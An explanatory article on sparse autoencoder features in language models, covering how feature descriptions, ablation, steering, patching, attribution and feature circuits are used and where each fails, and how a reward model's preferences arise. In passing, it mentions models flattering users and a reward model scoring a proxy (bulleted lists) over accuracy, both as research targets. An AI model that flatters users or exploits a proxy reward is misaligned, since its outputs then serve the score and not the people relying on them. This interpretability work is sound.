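# Using sparse autoencoder features to explain model behaviour and find what drives preference and reward

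## Features, interventions and reward models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Many features match something a person can name, such as apostrophes, legal language or Chinese text. Since 2023, researchers have trained SAEs on language models ranging from a one-layer toy model to GPT-4. They use the features to study why a model gave a particular answer and which part of its internal state produced a behaviour. More recently, researchers have also begun to study what makes a human rater, or a model trained to imitate one, prefer one answer to another.

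All of this work faces the difficulty of showing that a feature causes a behaviour. Researchers can easily use an SAE to see that a feature is active while a model flatters its user, but they need an experiment to show that the feature causes the flattery, and the experiment can go wrong in several ways.

### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represents "Colosseum" as four tokens. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation.

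Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector at that position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the whole computation as a running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the blocks change the stream by addition, a researcher can add or subtract a vector partway through the model and let the remaining layers run.

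Many neurons seemed impossible to interpret, although they are the obvious units to study. Ferrando and colleagues define neurons as the individual values inside a feed-forward block just after its nonlinear function. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. These combinations interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference is tolerable because most concepts are absent from most texts.

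Shortage of space may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated situations. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that fires for two. Some researchers now think the case against analysing models by their neurons was overstated, including Arora, Wu and colleagues in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

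### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE leaves the neurons alone and looks for better directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of coefficients z, and its decoder uses the coefficients to build an approximation x̂:

z = f(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and f is an activation function that sets most of the coefficients to zero. (Some versions add another offset inside f.) Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature. A feature is active, or "fires", at a token when its coefficient there is above zero. The rebuilt activation is b plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. *Qwen-Scope*, a set of SAEs that the Qwen Team (2026) released for its own models, has typical sizes. For Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, each SAE has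 about 65,000 features and allows 50 or 100 to be active at a token.

Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Let b be zero, and let two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. If their coefficients are 2 and 1, the decoder produces

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Suppose the true activation was (2.7, 0.7). The reconstruction error is the true activation minus the SAE's reconstruction, (2.7, 0.7) − (2.6, 0.8) = (0.1, −0.1). In two dimensions, a better encoder could remove this error by using coefficients of 2.175 and 0.875. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, usually no choice of coefficients would remove the error completely.

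The two directions in the example overlap, so measuring how far the activation points along each one gives 2.7 and 2.18, and the second figure is more than twice the correct coefficient. The encoder therefore has to learn to discount the part that the other feature already accounts for.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², while some rule keeps z sparse. These aims conflict because using fewer active features generally makes the reconstruction less accurate. Early SAEs, including those in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and added a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. This L1 penalty makes most coefficients zero, but it also reduces those that should be large, an effect called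 shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead*. It sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Suppose the encoder computes 0.3 for a feature when it is absent and 2.0 when it is present. Plain ReLU keeps the false 0.3. Lowering the offset by 0.5 removes it but also reduces the true value to 1.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 gives 0 and 2.0. The training penalty counts the active features regardless of size (the L0 penalty). Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient for ordinary training, so the team estimated how the average loss would change as the threshold moved.

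TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. Large SAEs tend to have many dead features, which never activate. In their tests, up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, and with countermeasures they reduced this to 7%.

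Accurately reconstructing a model's activations does not prove that an SAE's features are real parts of the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own feature, but nobody would learn anything from it. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether networks are in some deep sense made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

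### What the reconstruction leaves out

An explanation built from SAE features covers only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs, so the size of the reconstruction error matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their largest SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The most common measure of an SAE, the share of the variance in the activations that it reproduces, is much more lenient. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how this measure can mislead. Language models often contain a few very large outlier values, which put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction accurately scores well even if it reproduces the rest poorly. If the direction holds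 a share w of the variance and the SAE copies it almost perfectly, the reported error is only about (1 − w) times the error on everything else. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they compared, standard SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance, which may well contain whatever drives a given behaviour.

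### Descriptions are hypotheses

A trained SAE's features have no labels, so researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly and looking for what they share. With tens of thousands of features or more, they have a language model read the top examples and write a short description. To test the description, they can ask a language model to use it to predict where the feature will fire in new text, then correlate the predictions with the actual coefficients. In 2023 the results were mixed. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the first five features in one SAE, and the scores ranged from 0.57, for a feature tied mainly to the number 5, to −0.11, for one described as "actions performed by a subject or object".

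Another approach is to find which words a feature pushes the model towards. The feature's decoder direction lies in the same space as the residual stream, so multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, with the highest scores for the words the feature promotes most. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that this works at intermediate layers because all layers add to the same stream and their contents stay roughly comparable with the output vocabulary. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the top-scoring words to a language model to get a description of the feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examine a Gemma-2-9B feature whose top words include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". However,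 by thresholds they set partly by hand, only about a quarter of the features in that model point to a coherent group of words.

A feature's description is a guess, and it can fail even when it sounds right. It may be too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" scored highly. A description may also hold for little beyond the examples that activate the feature most strongly. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rewording a text without changing its meaning can stop features in TopK SAEs, especially rare ones, from firing. Finally, a correct description may fit many features, and *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that such a description does not identify any of them.

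The most important distinction here is between what activates a feature and what effect the feature has on the model. A description based on top examples covers the texts that activate the feature. Liu and Deng call this kind of interpretation correlational because it doesn't show how the model would change if the feature were removed.

### Ablation, steering and patching

To test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour, researchers change the feature's activation while the model runs and observe the output. This is a fair test because the SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, without regard to what the model writes afterwards.

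Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting its coefficient to zero or to its average. In the example above, zeroing the second feature subtracts (0.6, 0.8) from the true activation and leaves (2.1, −0.1), which still includes the reconstruction error. If the researcher had also replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the result would have been (2, 0), and any change in the output would reflect the loss of both the feature and the error. Delisle and Tan use the reconstruction, but they isolate the feature's effect by comparing against a run with the full reconstruction. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fired on certain apostrophes, the logit for a following "s", as in "let's", fell the most. Liu and Deng ablated features with coherent word lists. Depending on the layer, the logit of the top word moved by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02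 to 0.13 for similar features without such lists.

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activation, giving h + αd, where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The Qwen Team used it on a model that switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. They ranked the features by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer. A feature for Chinese text ranked near the top, and suppressing it removed the Chinese.

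Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then repeat the second run with a single activation taken from the first. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to individual features. They set the coefficients of chosen features to their values in the other run and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Running these experiments on every feature takes a lot of compute, so many studies begin with attribution, which uses gradients to quickly estimate what an ablation would do.

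### Preference pairs and the reward model

Developers often train language models on human judgements, collected as preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one the rater preferred. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model as typically a language model whose output layer is replaced by one that produces a single number, the reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a second model, the policy model, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

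The standard training objective is the Bradley–Terry loss. For a prompt x with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, it is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The model treats σ of the difference as the probability that a rater would pick y_c. If the chosen answer scores 3.2 and the rejected one 1.2, the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With the scores the other way round the loss would be 2.13.

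The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, so rewards of 103.2 and 101.2 give the same loss as 3.2 and 1.2. Adding the same amount to the rewards for all answers to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, even if the amount differs between prompts. Training therefore doesn't determine whether an answer about tax law with a reward of 5 is better than a poem with a reward of 3.

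A feature that fires because the prompt is about medicine may correlate with high rewards across a dataset. But if the reward is a weighted sum of feature coefficients and this feature is equally active on both answers to a prompt, it cancels out of the difference between their rewards and cannot explain why one was preferred.

### Where a preference can sit

A "driver of preference" may be a fact about the human labels, the reward model or the policy model. Suppose raters always picked the more accurate answer, and the accurate answers happened to contain more bulleted lists. Accuracy drove the labels, but the reward model could have learned to score lists highly, because lists would have predicted the labels nearly as well as accuracy did. A policy model trained on those scores would then write lists, perhaps because it has an internal estimate of what will score well, or perhaps only because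 training made lists more likely.

Preference labels, reward models and policy models each require different evidence. To study the labels with an SAE, researchers run the answers through a language model and check which features separate the chosen from the rejected. Ablating one of these features doesn't affect the rater, so testing what causes the rater's preference requires editing the answers and collecting new labels. In a reward model, researchers can test a feature directly by ablating it and checking whether the gap between the two answers' scores closes. In a policy model, they can turn the feature up or down and observe changes in what the model writes or does. A feature that shifts the reward model's score may have no counterpart in the policy model.

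## From a feature that fires to a feature that causes

Researchers who write that a feature is "behind" a behaviour may mean any of five things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The feature fires on this text | Run the SAE and read the coefficient |
| Associated | It fires more, or less, when the behaviour occurs | Compare coefficients in cases with and without the behaviour |
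| Contributing | By a gradient estimate, it moved the output | Multiply the gradient by the change in the coefficient (attribution) |
| Necessary | Without it, the behaviour disappears | Ablate it |
| Sufficient | Adding it produces the behaviour | Steer with it, or patch it in, where the behaviour was absent |

The claims get stronger down the table, but none implies the next. A feature for full stops is active in almost every answer, so its activity doesn't distinguish honest answers from flattering ones. A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. Steering with a feature can produce a behaviour even if the feature is inactive whenever the model shows that behaviour without steering.

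### Features that fire when a robot fails

In robot control, the activity of some SAE features is clearly associated with success or failure. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it 500 times in simulation, from 50 starting positions on each of ten household tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on its activations. For each feature, they took the 30 runs in which it had been most active over any 40 consecutive steps, and counted the failures. The model failed in 29 of the 30 runs for feature 480, but in only 2 of the 30 for feature 1578.

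Three other features also scored 29 failures out of 30, but they are weaker evidence than feature 480, whose top runs came from four tasks. Their top runs all came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, which the robot failed 88% of the time. Thirty random runs of that task would contain about 26 failures, so a feature that fired whenever two moka pots were present would score nearly as well.

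Nobody has tested whether feature 480 causes failure. Rogers and colleagues did not change any feature while the robot was running, and they describe such features as markers of an outcome rather than its causes. The failure may even cause the feature to fire. Feature 480 rises and stays high while the robot stands almost still beside the object it should pick up. The SAE reads activations from the model's first layer, averaged over the image, so the feature may reflect what a stalled arm looks like.

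The experiment would not be hard to run, because the team had already restored saved simulator states and let the model continue four times from each to estimate when a run became hopeless. They could repeat those continuations with feature 480 suppressed, then with a random feature suppressed, and compare the success rates. A warning system does not need this test, because a feature can predict failure without causing it. The team's predictor used SAE features from before the point of no return and separated later failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

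### Why association does not settle the effect

Suppose two numbers inside a model are equal on every natural text, but the output depends on only one of them. The other predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it does nothing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives this example and proves a general version. Natural texts can only show how the output changes along directions in which activations vary between texts. Two models could agree on every observed text and still respond in opposite ways to a push in another direction, and no statistic computed from the observed activations and outputs could tell them apart. In the paper's experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions, so nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside the observed directions.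 A larger sample would cover more directions.

They also measured the gap, using GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They predicted the effect of ablating a feature in two ways, by regressing the output on the feature's activity and by estimating the effect from gradients. Among ablations that had any effect, the regression got the direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases, while the gradient estimate was right in 91% to 97%. The regression scored below 50% partly because it used only the last token, where many of the features never fired, and the team counted a prediction of zero as wrong. But the estimates also differed in size, and for steering the gradient estimate was typically 3% to 5% of the regression's.

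In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had ranked 39 features by how closely their activity was associated with the answer. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely.

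A very selective feature can also have a small effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this with indirect object identification, a standard task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that appears once. Munigety trained a small SAE on GPT-2 small and picked ten features that each fired far more when a particular name was the answer than when it was the repeated name. The feature for "Sid" fired 321 times more strongly and the feature for "Jane" 19 times. Ablating the Sid feature reduced the right answer's lead by 0.34 logits, and ablating the Jane feature reduced it by 1.16. Across all ten, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56. A ratio like 321 may only mean that the feature barely fired when the name was repeated. Ten features are too few to establish that the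 relationship is negative, but they are enough to show that selectivity is a poor substitute for an ablation.

### Attribution

Attribution estimates what a change to a feature would do without running the changed model. Let m be a metric, any single number computed from the output, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Let z be the feature's coefficient at one token and z_new the value a researcher wants to give it. The true effect is m(z_new) − m(z), which takes a separate run for every feature. If m were a straight line near z, its value after the change would be

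m(z_new) ≈ m(z) + (∂m/∂z)(z_new − z),

and so

estimated effect = (∂m/∂z)(z_new − z).

For ablation to zero this becomes −z(∂m/∂z). Raising z by one moves the activation h by the feature's decoder direction d, so ∂m/∂z is the dot product of d with the gradient of m with respect to h. This takes little compute, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradient with respect to h, and each feature then needs only one dot product.

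The estimate also works for patching. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) takes z from a run on "The teacher" and z_new from a run on "The teachers". Its metric is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

Attribution for ablation finds the features that changed an output, while the gradient alone also finds features that could change it but were off. Suppose feature A has a coefficient of 0 and a gradient of 5, while feature B has a coefficient of 4 and a gradient of 0.5. Ranking by gradient puts A first, and turning A up probably would change the output. But A was off, so ablating it changes nothing and its attribution is zero, whereas the attribution for ablating B is −2. In patching, however, a feature that was off can have a nonzero attribution, because z_new can be above zero. The feature's absence may be what distinguishes one prompt from the other.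 Researchers also compare attributions between two completions of the same prompt, for instance to look for features behind misaligned answers.

Attribution's weakness is that it assumes the output changes linearly with each feature. Let m = max(z₁, z₂), with z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 2.5, so that m = 3. A small change in z₁ changes m by the same amount, so the gradient is 1. For setting z₁ to zero, attribution therefore gives a predicted change in m of 1 × (0 − 3) = −3. The true change is only −0.5, because z₂ becomes the larger number and m drops to 2.5.

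Integrated gradients correct this by following the coefficient along the whole path from z to z_new:

estimated effect = (z_new − z) × (average of ∂m/∂z along the path).

With enough steps, the estimate for one coefficient is exact, because a function's slopes add up to its total change. In the example, the slope is 1 as z₁ falls from 3 to 2.5 and 0 below that, so the average slope is 1/6 and the estimate is −3 × 1/6 = −0.5. Marks and colleagues use ten steps, which would give a rough estimate here. Their spacing would put the points at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. Only 2.7 is above 2.5, so the average slope would be 1/10 and the estimate would be −0.3.

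| Set to zero | Attribution | Integrated gradients | True change in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | −3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both (single estimates added up) | −3 | −0.5 | −3 |

The bottom row shows a problem that better gradients don't solve. By every method, setting z₂ to zero causes no drop. Setting both z₁ and z₂ to zero causes a drop of 3, but the drops from ablating each one separately add up to only 0.5. A researcher who tested one feature at a time would conclude that z₂ is irrelevant and z₁ nearly so. To find such dependencies, researchers have to study features in groups, or circuits.

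In real models, attribution's straight-line estimate is often accurate enough. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients instead. Guo and colleagues found attribution almost exact for small steering pushes. For pushes as large as a feature's highest observed activity, it still got the direction of the effect right nearly every time. At five times that size, its estimates were off by more than half for most features. Attribution is therefore good for shortlisting features, but researchers still have to test those features with changes of the size they care about.

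Attribution can also estimate what made a feature fire, by using the feature's coefficient as the metric. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature for "despair" in an image model. It fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor, but attribution traced the activity to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Attention moves information between positions, so the place where a feature fires may not contain what triggered it. To check this, the team added patches of the original image to a blank one, one by one. Starting with the patches that had the highest attribution restored the feature's activity better than starting with those where it had fired most.

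### Two ways to remove a feature

Ablating feature i by subtraction leaves h − zᵢdᵢ, while using an edited reconstruction also removes the reconstruction error ε, leaving h − zᵢdᵢ − ε. Removing the error can do more harm than removing the feature. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with the full reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that matches the uncertainty in the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan compare against the full reconstruction, which excludes this damage from the result, but they still measure the feature's effect in a damaged model, where later layers may respond to it differently.

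The experimenter also has to choose a replacement value. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer an average to zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that either value can take a model too far from any activation it would really produce. Zero is less artificial for SAE features, since a typical feature is already at zero on most tokens. The objection is stronger for a feature that fires on almost every token.

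In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) subtracted features to study what makes models write stories. They had language models rate 13,530 short texts for how story-like they were, and selected the features whose average activity correlated at least 0.5 with the ratings. This gave 695 features in GPT-2 small, 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the whole set at every token except the first, which carries unusually large activations, and tested the models on 394 other texts that people had rated. The more story-like the text, the more subtracting the features hurt the model's predictions, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.86. It also changed the texts the models wrote, lowering their scores on a five-point scale for how far a text follows someone who acts by 1.86 points for Gemma and 1.53 for Llama.

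### Control features

Any large enough edit will damage a model, so these numbers mean little without a comparison. The usual control is to make the same edit with random features. Liu and colleagues ablated ten random sets of the same size for each model. The correlation with story-likeness was near zero (0.01 to 0.07), and the scores for the generated texts fell by only 0.36 points in Gemma and 0.06 in Llama.

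The control is weaker than it looks, because the sets match only in the number of features. A feature must fire on many texts to correlate this well with story-likeness, but most random features are inactive on most texts, so ablating them probably removed much less from the activations. The selection method also explains part of the result. Subtracting features that are more active on stories removes more from the activations on stories, whatever the features represent, and in each model some of the chosen features had labels such as "punctuation and sentence endings". Guo and colleagues guarded against this kind of mismatch by dividing each effect by the size of the edit. After this correction, features chosen by attribution still had larger effects than features chosen by correlation.

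In the story experiment, a second task is a better check, because general damage to the model should have hurt both tasks. Compared with the random ablations, removing the chosen features cut accuracy at picking the right ending for an English story by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. Accuracy on elementary science questions rose by 2.6 points in Gemma and fell by 0.3 in Llama.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) quantifies the same idea on artificial data where the true features are known. Its "ablation specificity" is the drop in the target feature divided by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the ablation changed the target about as much as it changed the other features on average.

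Even a well-controlled result may apply only to a set of features as a whole, not to each feature in it. Liu and colleagues grouped their features by whether each correlated best with characters who act, sequences of events or a vivid setting. Ablating only the character features lowered the event score of Llama's stories by 2.02 points, more than ablating only the event features did (1.59). They did not ablate features one by one, because that would have taken too much computing, so their causal claims cover only sets of features.

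### When ablation misses a cause

A feature can matter even if ablating it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate, where either of two components is enough, so removing one leaves the output intact. They also describe backup components, which become active only when a researcher disables the usual one. In one experiment they cite, backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only the remaining 30%.

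*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, relies on steering because ablating a feature may not remove the information it carries. Several features may share the same information, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The information may also be available at several tokens, in which case the model can recover what the researcher removed.

Munigety's ablation of name features in GPT-2 small shows how hard it is to interpret a negative result. With 15 of the features ablated at once, the model still gave the right name on 98.4% of prompts, and the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell only from 3.71 logits to 3.33. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it. However, the ten most selective features each responded to a different name, so the ablation probably removed only one or two relevant features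 on any one prompt. Ablating a single feature lowered the right name's logit by about 0.67 on average, far too little to overturn a lead of 3.71. The experiment shows that the model can answer correctly without one such feature, but not how many it can lose before it fails.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features in small chat models. When they suppressed one at a time, the models still handled unrelated tasks. When they suppressed all three at the same strength, the answers collapsed into placeholder text. Suppressing three features is also a bigger edit than suppressing one, so such a test needs random directions of matched size as a control, which their method includes.

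A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient. In an AND gate, for example, the output needs both components. Removing either one stops the output, but adding one without the other does nothing.

### Producing the behaviour

To test sufficiency, researchers put a feature into a run where the behaviour was absent. The patching experiment of Cunningham and colleagues was an early example, with Pythia-410M and indirect object identification. Their base sentence was of the form "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". In the other sentence a new name, such as Vanessa, replaced Bob. For a chosen set of features F, they changed the activation at each token from x to

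x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ, summed over the features j in F,

where c̄ⱼ is the coefficient in the run with the new name, cⱼ the coefficient in the base run and fⱼ the decoder direction. They ranked the features on 50 examples, with the search method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, then patched more and more of them. After each step they measured how far the model's predictions still were from those for the new name. SAE features closed a given part of the gap with fewer patches, and smaller edits, than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The sparsest SAEs never came as close as the others, however many features the team patched, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

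Patching uses coefficients that the model produced on a real sentence. Steering lacks this safeguard because the researcher chooses the steering strength, and the result may not match the feature's label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with features that fired most strongly on statements such as a chatbot's reminder that it is an AI. Qwen3-1.7B drifted into a contemplative voice, and Gemma-2-2B began to write as "we". The label described when the features fired but was a poor guide to how they changed the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect.

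In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used most of these tests to study why a model answers some factual questions and declines others. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that fired often on one group and rarely on the other, and kept those that did so for all four types of item. The "known" feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" feature on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", but so far this shows only that the features are associated with the two groups.

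The team then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown items. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the model declined to answer almost all of them. The "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the unsteered model declined to answer, while the model steered with the "known" feature made up an answer. As a control, the team repeated the steering with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

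The "unknown" feature probably works through the attention heads in later layers that normally retrieve facts about the item. Turning the feature up reduced these heads' attention to the item's name. The SAE was trained on the base model, before any chat training, so chat training probably taught the model to decline by reusing an existing signal.

This is good evidence that the "unknown" direction is sufficient to make the model decline, but the added vector was about twice as long as the activation, probably far more than any real question would produce. Adding random features at the same strength helps rule out the possibility that any vector this large would make the model decline, but this control doesn't test whether the "unknown" feature has the same effect at its natural strength.

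To test whether the feature was necessary, the team edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, and the model declined to answer far less often. This edit removes more than the feature, because it also deletes what other features contribute along that direction, at every layer and token. The result therefore supports a claim about the direction, and zeroing only the feature's coefficient would be a narrower test. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

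## Features that act together

Explaining a model's behaviour requires knowing how its features affect one another, as well as which ones pass an ablation test. Suppose a model continues "The parents" with "are". One feature may detect the plural subject and another may promote plural verbs, and ablating either would make "are" less likely. A list of these two features would not show that the first activates the second.

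Adding up separate effects doesn't give the effect of a group either, as the max example showed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Eleven attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) either supply the name or back up the heads that do. Ablating each head separately lowered the right name's lead by amounts that sum to 0.67 logits, but ablating all eleven together lowered it by 1.30. For a random set of heads of the same size, the sum and the joint effect were about equal.

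A feature circuit is a graph that records such dependencies. Its nodes are SAE features and the SAEs' reconstruction errors. Its edges are estimates of how much one node affects the output through another.

### Building a feature circuit

Marks and colleagues introduced the method on Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer, and split each of these activations into the SAE's reconstruction and its error. This leaves the model's output unchanged but makes every coefficient and every error a separate node whose effect they can estimate.

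They then choose a metric and pairs of contrasting inputs, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is" and the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers". In one version of this subject–verb agreement task, a clause separates the subject from its verb. "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", even though the nearest noun is plural. Because a node's score depends on how much its value differs between the two sentences, a feature that is equally active in both scores zero. The circuit therefore includes what makes the verb singular or plural, but not what makes the model expect a verb.

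Each node gets a score from integrated gradients. Where all the sentences follow one template, the same feature at "athlete" and at "like" counts as two nodes. For ordinary text, the team adds up a feature's effects over all positions. An edge from an earlier node u to a later node d gets the score

edge effect = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u_new − u).

If u falls by 3, each unit of u adds 0.4 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.5 to the metric, then the edge from u to d scores 0.5 × 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6. Between neighbouring layers of the residual stream, u can affect d directly or through the attention and MLP blocks in between. The indirect routes have their own edges, so the team subtracts their effects to avoid counting them twice.

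Finally, they discard nodes and edges whose estimated effects fall below chosen thresholds. Higher thresholds give a smaller circuit that is easier to read but accounts for less of the behaviour.

All these scores are estimates, so the team tests the finished circuit by ablation. They set every node outside the circuit C to its average value and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

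where m(M) is the average metric for the full model, m(C) the metric with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) the metric with every node ablated. If these are 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5, faithfulness is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. To test completeness, they ablate the circuit instead, keep everything else, and compute the same ratio. A result near 0 means the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit. A high result means the model has another route that the circuit misses.

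### Subject–verb agreement and the error nodes

On new sentences, feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance. When Marks and colleagues built circuits from neurons, they needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few nodes in the feature circuit eliminated the performance, but they had to ablate hundreds of neurons to get the same effect. The team made these measurements from layer 2 upwards because nodes in the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words, and the new sentences contained different words.

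The comparison favours the features, as the team acknowledges, because some of the nodes are errors, and an error node is a vector as long as the activation itself, while a neuron is one number. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. When the team removed the residual-stream errors, the model's performance broke down, and even large circuits recovered only part of it. Removing the attention and MLP errors hurt performance less.

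Marks and colleagues include error nodes because their features don't capture everything that drives the behaviour. An error node can show where an effect occurs, but nobody can interpret what the node represents. The error nodes don't produce the behaviour on their own, since ablating the few most important features eliminated the model's performance even with every error node left in place.

A circuit small enough for a person to read may account for little of the behaviour. For sentences with an intervening clause, the team raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left and labelled them by hand. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the intervening clause and help carry the subject's number to its end, where the verb comes. This account is plausible, and the circuit overlaps heavily with the one for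 sentences with an intervening phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). But the first circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's preference for the right verb comes from nodes outside it.

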